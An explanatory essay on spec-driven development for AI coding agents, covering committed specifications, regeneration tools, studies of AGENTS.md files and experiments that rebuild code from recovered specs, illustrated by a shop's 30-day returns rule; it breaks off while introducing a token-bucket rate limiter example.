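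A tool can use the comparison to find changes in behaviour and leave people to judge them. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system in which models write tests that are meant to fail when a risky code change alters what the program does. Automatic filters remove likely false alarms, which cuts human review by 70%, and engineers then say whether they intended the change in behaviour. The system has stopped serious bugs from reaching Meta's products. But it depends on an engineer who knows what the code change was for, and it detects only changes in behaviour. If the shop's program has refused returns on day 30 since its first commit, comparing it with an earlier version will not flag that behaviour for review.

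## What it means to commit a specification and regenerate the code

If the shop's program has refused returns on day 30 since its first commit, someone has to write down that it should accept them. The full proposal is to save that statement in the repository, have agents generate the code from it, and make later changes by editing the statement and regenerating the code. Current tools mostly do less. They have people write a spec before the code, but often leave each team to decide what happens to it afterwards.

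### A specification for the returns rule

An entry for the shop's time limit could be as short as this:

```markdown
# Returns: time limit

Rule: Customers may return goods up to and including the 30th day
after purchase.

Boundary case: The day of purchase is day 0. A return requested on
day 30 goes through. One requested on day 31 does not.

The return limit is 30 days because the supplier takes goods back until 45 days after we sell them. That leaves us 15 days to receive the parcel and send it on.

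Rejected alternative: A 45-day limit. Goods returned near the end
would reach the supplier too late, and we would bear the cost.
```

An agent needs only the rule and the boundary case to write the correct comparison, `days_since_purchase <= 30`. The reason and the rejected alternative don't affect the program, and no test can check them. They become useful when something changes. If the supplier cuts its limit from 45 days to 35, a reader can see that the shop's limit may have to change too. If a manager later suggests 45 days to match a competitor, an agent can point out why the owner decided against it.

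With this entry, an agent that finds `days_since_purchase < 30` can report a bug without asking the owner, as long as the entry is still current.

### From the owner's intent to the code and back

| Step | What the team saves in version control | What people review | What the team may delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the intent | The rule, its reason and the known boundary cases | Whether this is what the owner wants | Rough notes |
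| Generate the code | The code, and the instructions the agent worked from | The agent's plan, if it writes one | The plan, once its decisions are in the spec |
| Check the code | Tests based on the spec | Failing tests, and whether the expected results follow from the spec | Failed attempts |
| Commit | The spec, code and tests together | The whole change | Leftover drafts |
| Change the rule | The edited spec, with new code and tests | The edit, then any other change in behaviour | The old code for that rule |

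Anthropic recommends that companies follow a similar procedure. A team first commits a file called intent.md, and the product owner accepts or rejects it by merging or closing the proposed change. An agent then writes a spec with numbered requirements, which later plans and reviews can cite. The team also logs the prompt that produced the spec and the versions of any company policies the agent applied.

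In Anthropic's example, the spec for a claims portal records that another system allows only 50 requests a second. A cache should keep the portal under that limit, but nobody has load-tested it. A later agent might find the cache in the code, but it probably wouldn't find the limit or learn that the cache is untested.

In the last step, an agent can regenerate all of the code or only part of it. Suppose the owner cuts the return period to 25 days. The agent could regenerate all of the shop's code from the edited spec, but it might also change the checkout page in ways nobody asked for. Regenerating only the affected part avoids this, but the agent has to know which code depends on the return period.

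Phoenix VCS, an unfinished tool from the software developer and investor Chad Fowler, is an attempt to track these dependencies. It links each line of a spec to the code generated from it. When someone edits a line, Phoenix regenerates only the affected code and identifies which other modules need rechecking.

Even a team that considers its code disposable has good reason to keep the running version. The team may need to restore it if the new version fails, or compare the two to find unwanted changes.

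### Three degrees of spec-driven development

People use "spec-driven development" to mean different practices. Birgitta Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, divided them into three levels after trying several tools. In spec-first development, people write a spec for the task at hand and may throw it away once the code is finished. In spec-anchored development, they keep the spec and edit it when the feature changes, but may also edit the code. In spec-as-source development, they edit only the spec.

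Every approach she found was at least spec-first, but many were vague about what should happen to the spec over time, which matters most to a maintainer. If the shop's owner writes the returns entry, has an agent build the feature and then deletes the entry, the first agent benefits, but the next one has to guess the owner's intent from the code.

Spec-anchored development gives the next agent a spec to check the code against, but the spec must also be maintained. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) calls this "another set of files to keep current". Spec-as-source seems to remove that problem, since any disagreement is by definition an error in the code, but it requires the spec to contain everything the owner cares about, including things the owner has never thought to mention.

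Most teams may still be at the first level, though this is based on one developer's impression and not a survey. In *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development*, Jeremy D. Miller (2026) thinks the most common form is "just" writing more detailed Markdown files, which somebody hopefully reviews before giving them to an agent. Miller's own team treats spec-driven development as a continuation of behaviour-driven development, an older practice in which teams describe what they want through concrete examples that can also serve as tests.

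### The tools in late 2026

GitHub's Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit that works with many coding agents, reached version 1.0.0 a year after its first commit. Its stated goal is close to spec-as-source. GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* describes specifications as "directly generating working implementations rather than just guiding them". In the standard process, the agent writes a spec, a plan and a list of tasks, each in its own file, before it writes the code. People are supposed to check each file before the agent moves on.

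The team decides what happens to those files later. Spec Kit's *Spec Persistence Models* describes three options, none of them the default. A team can leave each finished spec unchanged as a historical record and write a new one for every change. It can edit the spec first and then regenerate the plan and task list from it. Or it can allow edits to any of the files and reconcile them by hand. Spec Kit can therefore support spec-first or spec-anchored work, depending on how the team handles its specs.

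According to the guide, the plan and the task list are disposable when a team regenerates files from the spec, but deleting them can lose the reasons for decisions. If only the plan mentioned the shop's supplier, deleting the plan would remove the reason for the 30-day limit.

Spec Kit also does little for the existing parts of an unsupervised codebase. Installing it does not produce specifications for what the program already does, according to GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project*. GitHub advises teams to start with one limited change and to document the whole system only if they want that inventory for its own sake. If a team's first spec is for exporting orders to a spreadsheet, an agent still has no way to know whether day 30 should count.

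Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, produces separate documents for requirements, design and tasks. Böckeler considered it mostly spec-first in 2025, because every example she found covered a single task. Kiro's later documentation explains how to edit the requirements or design after a change and then update the tasks, so a team can also use the tool in a spec-anchored way.

Kiro also has specs for bug fixes, which record what the system does now, what it should do instead and what must not change. For the shop, the spec could record that the system refuses returns on day 30 but should accept them, and that it must still refuse returns on day 31. The user has to supply the expected behaviour.

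Tessl is harder to classify. Its definition, which Böckeler quotes, makes specs "the primary artifact" and has agents generate code to match them, wording that matches spec-as-source. But Tessl's website now also has a registry, and Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026) offers conference sessions as "interactive skills", which are packaged instructions for agents. A skill can help an agent with many projects, but it doesn't state what a particular program should do. The original definition may no longer describe most of what Tessl offers.

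CodeSpeak, still an alpha release, comes closest of the four to making the spec the thing people edit. It starts from existing code, and users can hand some modules over to it while leaving the rest as ordinary code. However, it relies on the existing code for behaviour that the spec doesn't mention.

### Prompts as source code

Grove wants people to keep specs partly so that they can discuss and agree on their goals, and says that without a spec "you just have a vague idea". Grove also argues that throwing away prompts is like shredding source code and keeping the binary, the compiled program that a machine runs.

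The comparison works well for what people lose when they delete a prompt. If the owner typed the supplier's 45-day limit only into a prompt, deleting it deletes the only record of that reason. The comparison is weaker for what people can rebuild, because a compiler given the same source and settings produces a program that behaves the same way every time. An agent told to accept returns "within 30 days" may write `<` today and `<=` next month, since both fit the instruction.

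The generated code therefore contains decisions that the prompt left open. Developers can recompile a deleted binary in a few minutes, but deleting generated code may lose behaviour that customers rely on. This is a reason to keep both the spec and the code, at least until the spec covers the decisions that matter.

Practitioners haven't settled the question either. Web Directions' *Spec is the source* (2026), a report on a Melbourne conference, says the event's "most productively contested claim" was that code becomes a by-product of the spec.

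### Writing the specification after the code

A common objection to spec-driven development is that people rarely know what they want before they see a program running. Chad Fowler, known for the advice to delete the code and keep the spec, agrees in *The Spec Can Come Later* (2026). He says that many readers took his advice as a rule to write the spec first, but that his own first attempts at specifying a system are always wrong, and that some requirements only become apparent when an implementation breaks them.

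In Fowler's version, a developer starts with a vague idea, works on the code until it does the right thing, and writes the spec. An agent then rebuilds the program from that spec. The rebuilt program is "how you find out whether you wrote it down". He cites AfterVibe, in which researchers rebuilt code changes from specs recovered from finished agent sessions.

The shop's owner, for example, may never think about day 30 until the website rejects a customer's return that day. The owner can then add that case to the spec, and a program regenerated from it should accept the return. If it doesn't, the spec's entry for that case is missing or unclear.

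A spec written after the code can easily record unintended behaviour as a requirement. Fowler writes that faithfully regenerating a bug only produces "a bug with better provenance". Someone still has to decide which behaviours found in the code are actual requirements.

One way to tell them apart is to look at what the user asked for. *Intent Recovery*, by Savvinov and Breslav, describes how CodeSpeak does this, using the example of Folio, a file manager of about 3,000 lines that its author vibe-coded with Claude Code. CodeSpeak reads the saved conversations, the code and its history, and divides the program into modules with the user's help. It first extracts what the user requested, tried or ruled out. It then drafts a spec for each module, removes claims that neither the conversations nor the code support, and adds any requests the draft missed.

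An earlier version of CodeSpeak didn't use the conversations. For Folio's built-in terminal it produced a 126-line spec, which Savvinov and Breslav call accurate but largely useless because it mostly repeats the code. For instance, it includes a long table of the codes that each key sends. The new 21-line spec explains that Folio passes almost every key press to the terminal so that programs such as the text editor vim work inside it. The old spec lacked this reason, which came from one of the author's prompts.

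The shorter spec contains more about intent, but deleting the code and rebuilding it from the spec would be risky. Some programs need the arrow keys to send different codes, and the new spec omits this because the author never asked for it. Savvinov and Breslav point out that the feature will keep working because the code for it is still there. An agent with only the 21-line spec might leave it out.

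The new spec also contradicts itself. One part says that pressing Ctrl+R in the terminal makes Folio switch it to the current folder. Another part lists the only keys that Folio handles there, and Ctrl+R isn't among them. By that rule, Folio should pass Ctrl+R to the program running in the terminal, where it often searches earlier commands. The 126-line spec included Ctrl+R in its list. An agent with access to the code can resolve the contradiction, but one regenerating the terminal from the new spec alone would have to guess.

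In a summary of another of his essays, from June 2026, Fowler writes that mature systems contain validations, retries and timeouts that reflect lessons nobody wrote down. A developer who writes a short spec and then deletes such a system may have to relearn some of those lessons.

### What else a team can commit

A spec can span more than one file. Fowler (2026), in *The Specification Is Not a Document*, imagines a large, mature system in which no single document is the specification. Teams already keep several kinds of records, each preserving a different part of the intent.

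| Record | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Saved conversations | The user's own words, including reasons and options they turned down | They are long, may contain private information, and include wishes the user later dropped |
| Decision records | Why the team chose one option over another | Someone has to write them and mark the outdated ones |
| Agent instruction files | Standing rules, such as which command runs the tests | Agents read them in every session, even when they aren't relevant |
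| Behavioural specs | What the program should do, including boundary cases | Someone has to keep them current, and they never cover everything |
| Tests | The expected results for particular inputs, in a form that a machine can check | They seldom give reasons, and an agent may have copied the expected results from faulty code |

The returns rule would look different in each of them. The conversation might contain the owner's remark about the supplier, but also an early request for 14 days that the owner dropped ten minutes later. A decision record would explain why the owner rejected 45 days. A test would show that day 30 counts, but not why the limit is 30. An instruction file would be a poor place for the rule, because an agent fixing the site's search box doesn't need it. Böckeler makes a similar distinction between general context files, which apply to every session, and specs, which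 matter only for work on a particular feature.

For most projects, a sensible choice would be short behavioural specs that include their reasons, and tests based on those specs. Saved conversations with the agent are a useful backup because people can search them for reasons that nobody copied into the spec, but a team has to save them before the agent's local copies expire.

### Whether instruction files help agents

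Instruction files are the only one of these records that researchers have repeatedly tested with coding agents. More than 60,000 public repositories contain a file such as AGENTS.md. So far, controlled experiments have not found that these files clearly help agents complete more tasks.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), from the ETH Zurich group that built FixedBench, ran the larger of two such experiments in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had committed an instruction file. Four agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, with and without a generated file.

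The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could well be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files raised costs by 20–23% and slightly lowered the success rate on both sets of tasks, though these drops could also be chance. The developers' files did better than the generated ones by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038).

The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain the extra cost. But overviews of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only instructions that an agent can't find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions.

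These results provide little evidence about whether a committed spec would help an agent recover intent. A model had rewritten the descriptions of the 138 tasks to state the expected behaviour in enough detail for an agent to solve them. The descriptions therefore already gave the agents the user's intent, and the instruction file could add only general guidance. To test the value of a spec, researchers would have to leave the day 30 rule out of the task description and put it in a file that only some of the agents receive.

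A later, smaller study also found no clear effect. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17. The agents received no guidance, the full AGENTS.md file, or topic pages they could open when needed, with three attempts under each condition.

| Guidance | Claude Code, tasks passed | Codex, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
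| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The study had so few tasks that it could easily have missed a useful effect. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points.

Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. One example supports this less clearly. The maintainers wanted a program to renew its login token before a request could fail, but the agent made it retry after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. But if the task description didn't say which approach the maintainers wanted, one sentence in a spec might have been enough to prevent the mistake, and the repository's AGENTS.md didn't contain that sentence.

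The files did seem to help in one repository, where AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about 23% sooner when it had the file. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact. Still, Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including this kind of information, which an agent could otherwise learn only by waiting for the tests to finish.

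## Experiments that recover a specification and rebuild the code

Agents can often rebuild a code change or a small program from a specification that a model recovered from the finished work. But these experiments mostly score a rebuild by how well it matches the original code, which may itself be wrong. In the most relevant experiment, at Meta, the specs drew on both the code and the developers' conversations with the agent. The experiment didn't test specs recovered from code alone, so we don't know how much the conversations contributed.

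### From code to specification and back

In a round trip, a model reads existing code and writes a spec for it. A second agent, which hasn't seen the code, then rebuilds the program from the spec, and the researchers compare the two versions. Paltenghi and Chandra call this the regeneration test.

A pass shows that the spec, plus whatever the agent already knew or could look up, was enough to reproduce the behaviour the comparison covered. It doesn't show that the spec states what the owner wanted, because a spec that copied the shop's mistake about day 30 would pass and one that correctly guessed the owner's intent would fail.

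A failure may mean that the spec left something out, that the agent could not build what a clear spec described, or that the comparison rejected a reasonable alternative.

*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an omission. A Python function puts a space in front of a comment unless the comment already starts with a space or one of five punctuation marks. GPT-4o mini's description of the function didn't list the punctuation marks, so the rebuilt function checked for a hyphen, an equals sign and an asterisk instead. When the model wrote precise descriptions of 40 such functions, only 2% of the rebuilt versions gave the same results as the originals on every test, and about a third crashed. However, GPT-4o mini is a small and now old model, and it had to rebuild each function without seeing the rest of the project.

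Newer models do much better on short, self-contained programs. In *Beyond Source Code*, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 300 C programs from programming contests into Rust. The model worked from the C code, from a spec it had written from that code, or from both. The table shows how many translations passed all their tests.

| What the model received | Passed on first attempt | Passed within three attempts |
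|---|---|---|
| C code only | 282 | 296 |
| Spec only, as first written | 216 | 259 |
| Spec only, after refinement | 274 | 286 |
| C code and refined spec | 281 | 295 |

The first attempt is the better measure of what the spec contained, because the model received a report of its errors before each later attempt. The original specs were enough for 72% of the programs on the first attempt. The quality of the specs mattered too. When GPT-4o mini wrote them and GPT-5.2 still did the translation, 221 programs passed within three attempts, compared with 259 with the original specs.

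To refine a spec, the model first used it to rebuild the program in C. If the rebuilt program failed a test, the model compared the spec with the original code and rewrote the spec. One program calculated cube roots by improving a starting guess until it was close enough. The first spec didn't mention the starting guess, so the rebuilt program started from a different number and printed a slightly different answer. The refined spec gave the starting guess and the full formula.

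This made the translation match, but the spec now described how the program calculated its answer as well as what it should achieve. A user who just wanted a cube root might have accepted either answer. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure how often it occurred. Working from specs alone also had a benefit, as the Rust code contained 14 blocks that switched off the language's memory-safety checks, compared with 82 when the model worked from the C code.

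### AfterVibe's test on real coding sessions

Zaninotto (2025), in *vibe-spec*, described a tool that extracts specs from conversations with agents, on the grounds that the logs already contain the problem statements. Paltenghi and Chandra's later system, AfterVibe, adds the regeneration test.

The researchers collected one week's sessions in which developers at Meta worked with a coding agent on a change that was later merged. For each of 72 sessions, a model read the conversation and the final change and wrote a spec. Each spec covered the intent and its rationale, the essential design decisions and any facts an agent couldn't discover for itself, followed by a checklist of required behaviour. The researchers told the model to leave out code, names and file paths unless an agent would need them and couldn't find them in the repository.

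A fresh agent then received the spec and the repository from before the change. Paltenghi and Chandra expected the agent to work out many details from the surrounding code, such as naming conventions and how to build the program. They call this the environmental grounding hypothesis. If it is right, a spec needs to be concrete only about facts the agent can't discover there. The shop's spec would have to give the 30-day limit but could leave out how the website connects to its database.

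According to the prompt for writing the specs, the original change's tests are already in the working directory. If the rebuilding agent could read those tests, it could also have learned some of the expected behaviour from them.

### How the score works

Three graders assessed each rebuild, and their results were combined into a score from 0 to 6:

score = 3 × tests + 2 × conditions + alignment

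"Tests" is the fraction of tests from the original session that the rebuild passes. "Conditions" is the fraction of yes-or-no requirements that the rebuild meets, according to a model that inspects the code. "Alignment" is 1 if another model judges that the rebuild as a whole does what the conversation and the original change called for, and 0 otherwise.

Paltenghi and Chandra illustrate this with a tool that deletes leftover records when a tenant (one customer's separate part of a shared system) is removed. The old tool sent a delete command for every type of record, even types with no records, which used up a limited budget for database writes. A developer asked an agent to make the tool look first and delete only the records it found.

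The developer's summary for reviewers explained this idea clearly. But it didn't say that the tool should count failed reads separately from failed deletes, or skip a tenant only if both of its lists of groups were empty. An agent that worked from the summary counted both kinds of failure together and stopped when either list was empty. Its code also didn't compile, because the summary didn't mention a component the build needed. The code passed neither of the two tests, met three of the 12 conditions and failed the alignment check, so it scored 3 × 0 + 2 × 3/12 + 0 = 0.5. The rebuild from AfterVibe's spec passed everything and scored 6.

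The summary wasn't meant for this purpose, since reviewers can read the code alongside it. We also can't tell from the example whether the developer decided when to skip a tenant or just accepted what the agent wrote, and AfterVibe treats the behavior as a requirement in either case.

### What the rebuilds achieved

Four of the 72 rebuilds were not graded because of technical failures. The table compares the results for the other 68 with those for rebuilds from the developers' summaries.

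| | Developers' summaries | AfterVibe specs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 6 | 4.23 | 5.06 |
| Passed the tests | 60.0% | 72.1% |
| Passed the conditions | 64.0% | 86.8% |
| Passed the alignment check | 50.0% | 66.2% |

With AfterVibe's specs, 54.4% of the rebuilds passed every check, and the others had an average score of 3.93. The 54.4% pass rate is more informative than the average score for a maintainer who wants to replace the original code, because a rebuild that misses one important requirement can still score above 5.

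The comparison with the summaries may not use the same tasks on both sides. All three percentages for the summaries are possible with 50 tasks but not with 68 or 72. If the summary results leave out 18 or more tasks, some of the difference could come from which tasks were left out.

The conditions may also favour AfterVibe's specs. Paltenghi and Chandra made sure that the conditions didn't come from the specs, but the same model wrote both after reading the same conversation and code change. Both would therefore tend to cover the same details, which a developer writing a summary had no reason to include.

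The tests count most, but they are often easy to pass. Paltenghi and Chandra checked this by running each task's graders on code that should fail.

| Code being graded | Passed the conditions | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The original change | 100% | 100% |
| The original with about half removed | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| The repository before the change | 0% | 58.0% |
| An unrelated change | 1.4% | 51.4% |

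Many of the tests existed before the change or only checked that the program compiled, so an agent that did nothing would pass the tests on 58% of tasks and average at least 1.7 out of 6. The conditions are much better at detecting the wrong change, but they still passed nearly half of the changes that were missing about half of their code.

### Short specifications and copied code

Paltenghi and Chandra also varied how closely the specs followed the code. One version had a target of about 1,000 characters but averaged twice that. Another kept file paths, names and pieces of code. They measured copying as the share of the change's distinctive names and values that appeared word for word in the spec.

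| Type of spec | Average length in characters | Names and values copied | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,117 | 23.7% | 4.81 |
| Standard | 6,960 | 38.6% | 5.06 |
| Detailed | 11,836 | 62.6% | 5.55 |

The detailed specs scored highest, which Paltenghi and Chandra attribute largely to copying. Their main evidence is the pass rate on the alignment check, which compares the rebuild with the original. It was 66% with standard specs and 89% with detailed ones, and this gap accounts for just under half of the difference in score. But the pass rate on the tests also rose, from 72% to 87%, so the extra detail seems to have helped the agent get the behaviour right too.

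The short specs are better evidence for the environmental grounding hypothesis. They were about a sixteenth as long as the original changes and scored only 0.25 less than the standard specs. Average scores varied by up to 0.19 when Paltenghi and Chandra repeated the rebuilds with the same specs, so shortening the specs could have had almost no effect on scores. The short specs were also almost exactly as long as the developers' summaries, which averaged 2,129 characters and scored 4.23, so a spec's content seems to matter more than its length.

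Still, none of the experiments tested the agent without the repository, so they don't show directly how much it relied on the surrounding code. The agent may have got some of the missing details from the tests or from general knowledge of programming.

### Improving a specification after it fails

Thirty-one of the 68 specs scored less than 6, and AfterVibe tried to improve them in up to three rounds. In each round, a model received the old spec, the original change, the failed rebuild, a condition that the rebuild had missed and the grader's explanation. The model rewrote the spec, and a new agent tried to rebuild the code from it. AfterVibe kept the highest-scoring version for each task, which could be the original spec. The average score over all 68 tasks rose from 5.06 to 5.74.

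The model rewriting the spec had access to the original code, though the rebuilding agent still didn't. The rewriting model was also given the condition that the rebuild had failed, and the same condition counted towards the next score. The 5.74 therefore shows how good a spec can become when the original code and the failed condition are available to correct it. A team that had lost the original code couldn't use this process.

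Keeping the best of several attempts also raises the average score, even if the specs don't improve. Scores for repeated rebuilds from the same spec had a typical standard deviation of 0.49 points. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of four attempts would be about half a point above the average attempt. The 31 specs gained about 1.5 points each, so luck could explain around a third of the gain. It could explain much more if scores varied most on the tasks that needed improvement, which seems likely. To separate luck from improvements in the specs, researchers could rebuild from the unchanged specs three more times and keep the best score.

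In the shop example, refinement could even make the spec worse. Suppose the first spec said "within 30 days", and the agent built a program that accepted returns on day 30. A grader that treated the original code as correct would mark this as a failure, and the model would rewrite the spec to exclude day 30. The new spec would be more precise and match the code, but it would contradict what the owner intended.

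### Whether AfterVibe needed the conversation

AfterVibe used both the conversation and the code change to write all three types of spec, so there is no spec written without the conversation to compare them with. The developers' summaries can't serve as that comparison, because they differ from AfterVibe's specs in author, purpose and usually length. The difference between 5.06 and 4.23 therefore doesn't measure what the conversation added.

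A model might have written equally successful specs from the code change alone. In the tenant example, one of the "undiscoverable facts" is that the tool reports 2 for a failed delete and 3 for a failed read. An agent couldn't learn this from the old repository, but anyone could read it in the new code. Another is that the tool must limit how many deletes it sends to one service at a time because the usual rate limiter doesn't cover that service. A reason like this is more likely to have come from the conversation, but the paper doesn't trace its source.

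The choice of sessions also made it hard to show the conversation's value. Paltenghi and Chandra ran the tests and conditions on the original code and kept only the 72 of 81 sessions in which the code passed both. They attribute the nine exclusions to problems with the tests, not the code. But the same filter would have excluded a session in which the shop's owner asked for day 30 to count and the agent's code didn't count it. The conversation would have been most valuable in such a session, as the only evidence that the code was wrong.

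### Rebuilding whole libraries

*The Code of Theseus* tested documents that a model had recovered without conversation or reading most of the code. A conventional analysis program first listed the parts of each repository and the dependencies between them. The model received this dependency graph along with project files such as the README. For the parser generator ANTLR, the graph was 56,000 tokens long, compared with 653,000 for the source code. The model didn't see function bodies, so it would probably have missed the shop's 30-day limit unless the README mentioned it.

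The model used this material to write a statement of stakeholder intent, a list of requirements and a description of the architecture. The researchers had another model check only whether the code supported the statement of intent, because they accept that nobody can recover the original stakeholders' intent.

A coding agent then rebuilt 29 small Python libraries, given only the statement of intent in one condition and all three documents in the other. In both conditions it also received 30% of the tests, which it could run without limit, and the names of the modules (code files), classes and functions that the tests would import. The other 70% of the tests were held out for grading.

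| | Intent only | All three documents |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Visible tests passed | 49.8% | 51.2% |
| Similarity of modules to the original (F1) | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Runs that used all 1,000 steps | 68% | 70% |

The increase in held-out tests passed was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.8, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely for this agent.

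The agent's limits may have hidden some of the documents' value. It failed about half of the tests it could see and run, so a lack of information about the expected results can't explain all of its failures. It also used all 1,000 of its allowed steps in more than two thirds of the runs. A stronger agent with more time might have used the documents better or needed them less.

The documents did change how the agent organised its code. The researchers compared the agent's modules with the original library's, leaving out those the agent had been told to create. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's modules that the original also had, and recall (R) is the share of the original's modules that the agent created. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), combines the two. It rose from 0.54 to 0.63 over the 24 libraries for which the researchers could calculate it, a statistically significant increase. Most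 of the improvement came from recall.

Some of this may just be the agent reusing module names from the documents. The researchers found no sign that documents naming more modules helped more, but with so few libraries they could easily have missed such an effect. When both versions contained the same class or function, the extra documents didn't make the agent more likely to group it with the same code as in the original. So the agent seems to have learned from the documents which modules the library had, but little about its behaviour. For the shop, an agent with such documents might create a separate returns module and still not know how many days to allow for returns.

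Even the weaker condition included a recovered statement of intent, so the experiment doesn't show how well the agent would have done without any documents. The agent might have passed about a third of the held-out tests with only the interface and the visible tests.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) differs by giving agents the original program to run as well as its documentation. An agent with that access could find out what the shop does on day 30 by running the shop's program. The task tests whether an agent can copy behaviour it can observe, so success would be weak evidence that the documentation was complete.

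### A coding agent built from 926 words

In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) started with a specification and no original code. A language model wrote a 926-word spec for a simple coding agent. The spec covered the agent's command-line options, how it should use tools and handle errors, and the loop in which it calls a model and acts on the reply. Monperrus gave the spec to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and asked it to implement the agent in a single Python file. The resulting program worked without manual edits.

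Monperrus then gave this new agent the same spec and the same instruction, and it wrote a second coding agent. He checked both agents by hand and found that they satisfied the spec. He compares the result to the milestone when a compiler first translates its own source code. In his view, the spec is the lasting record of the program, and developers can regenerate the code whenever they need it.

The experiment shows that a 926-word spec can be enough to build a working program more than once. But a simple coding agent is a familiar kind of program, so a model can use its general knowledge to fill in much of what the spec omits. The generated agent also relies on a language model for its programming ability, so its success in writing the second agent shows only that its loop and tools worked well enough to produce one file.

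The spec also didn't have to recover earlier decisions. There was no existing program with customers who depended on its details, so any behaviour the spec left open was acceptable. If the spec set no limit on failed attempts, the first agent could stop after 20 and the second after 50, and both could satisfy it. In an established program, someone might rely on a limit of 20.

Monperrus says it is an open question whether the method works for much longer specs, and that earlier or smaller models fail even on this one. He cites OpenAI's million-line repository as the same pattern on an industrial scale. But Lopopolo describes agents extending and cleaning up that code, not deleting it and rebuilding it from the documents.

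### What the experiments have in common

The studies asked agents to do quite different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Where the spec came from | What else the builder had | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltenghi and Chandra | The conversation and the code change | The surrounding repository, and possibly the change's tests | 54.4% of rebuilt changes passed every check |
| *The Code of Theseus* | A dependency graph and project files | The interface and 30% of the tests | 35.8% of held-out tests passed with all documents |
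| Tadesse and colleagues | The full C code | Error reports after failed attempts | 86% of programs passed with the first specs, 95% with refined ones |
| Monperrus | A model wrote it before there was any code | Nothing from an earlier version | Both agents passed a check by hand |

We can't conclude from the table that conversations make better specs than dependency graphs. AfterVibe's agent added one change to a working repository, while the agent in *The Code of Theseus* had to write a whole library. The experiments also used different models, and one percentage is of changes while the other is of tests.

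Comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between studies. In both AfterVibe and the C translations, rebuilds matched the original better when the spec contained more detail from the code. The extra detail helps a team preserve behaviour, but it doesn't help them decide which behaviour was intended.

### How to measure what the conversation adds

Another study at Meta took the reverse approach to AfterVibe and withheld the code. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, had a model infer why developers had made 121 agent-written changes. The model could use the conversation, the agent's plans, linked documents and the title and summary of each change. Compared with the reasons a researcher had identified, its answers had an F1 score of 0.86, and engineers approved 101 of the 112 predictions they rated.

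These sources evidently contain a lot of information about intent, even without the code. But the titles and summaries may have contained explicit statements of the reasons, and the researcher had used the same kinds of evidence to decide on the right answers. Maddila and colleagues wanted to find out which sources mattered most, but their results don't include a test that removes one source at a time.

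Two studies of related tasks suggest that the conversation may add little when a model can see the developer's work. In *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026), models predicted developers' intent from a record of their activity. Removing edits from the record lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 9.35 percentage points, while removing developers' requests to an agent made little difference, probably because there were few of them. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 could identify the purposes of a change almost as well without the commit message. But neither study tested whether the code did what the developer wanted.

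A direct test would have one model write several specs for each finished coding session, all with the same length limit. One spec would use only the code change, one only the conversation, and one both. The conversation would have to exclude the agent's edits and any code the agent quoted, or the model could read the program there. A fourth spec, using only the developer's messages, would show whether the agent's replies add anything. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for chatbots, between the full history, the user's messages alone, and the last message alone.

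The same agent would then rebuild each change several times from the same starting repository, without the original change's tests. It should also rebuild each change from only a one-line description of the task, to show how much it can do without a spec.

The score should come from the developers, not the original code. Before seeing any of the specs, they could say what the program should do on particular inputs, especially those for which the rebuilds produce different results. For most inputs, a spec based on the code change alone would probably do well, because most merged code does roughly what its developer wanted. The sample should therefore include sessions in which the code turned out to be wrong, since the conversation would matter most there.

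## What a specification leaves out when code is rebuilt

Two agents can follow the same specification correctly and write programs that behave differently. Some differences won't matter to the owner, but others will break something customers rely on. Agents usually fill gaps in the specification without mentioning them, and they often fill them in the same way, so comparing several rebuilds can miss a gap.

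### One description, many programs

Pierce (2026), in *Properties for the People*, treats a specification as a set of allowed behaviours and a program as the behaviours it produces. Similarly, Hillel Wayne, who writes about software specifications, says in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* that every spec has a set of programs that satisfy it, and that a more precise spec has a smaller set.

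A token-bucket rate limiter shows how much a short description can leave open. The shop might use one to stop any single customer from flooding its website with requests. Each customer has a bucket of tokens that refills over time. A request spends some of the tokens, and the website refuses it if there aren't enough. Suppose the spec consists of this:

```
Write a token-bucket rate limiter for one customer.
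Capacity: 5 tokens. Refill: 1 token per second.

allow(now: float, cost: int) -> bool
```

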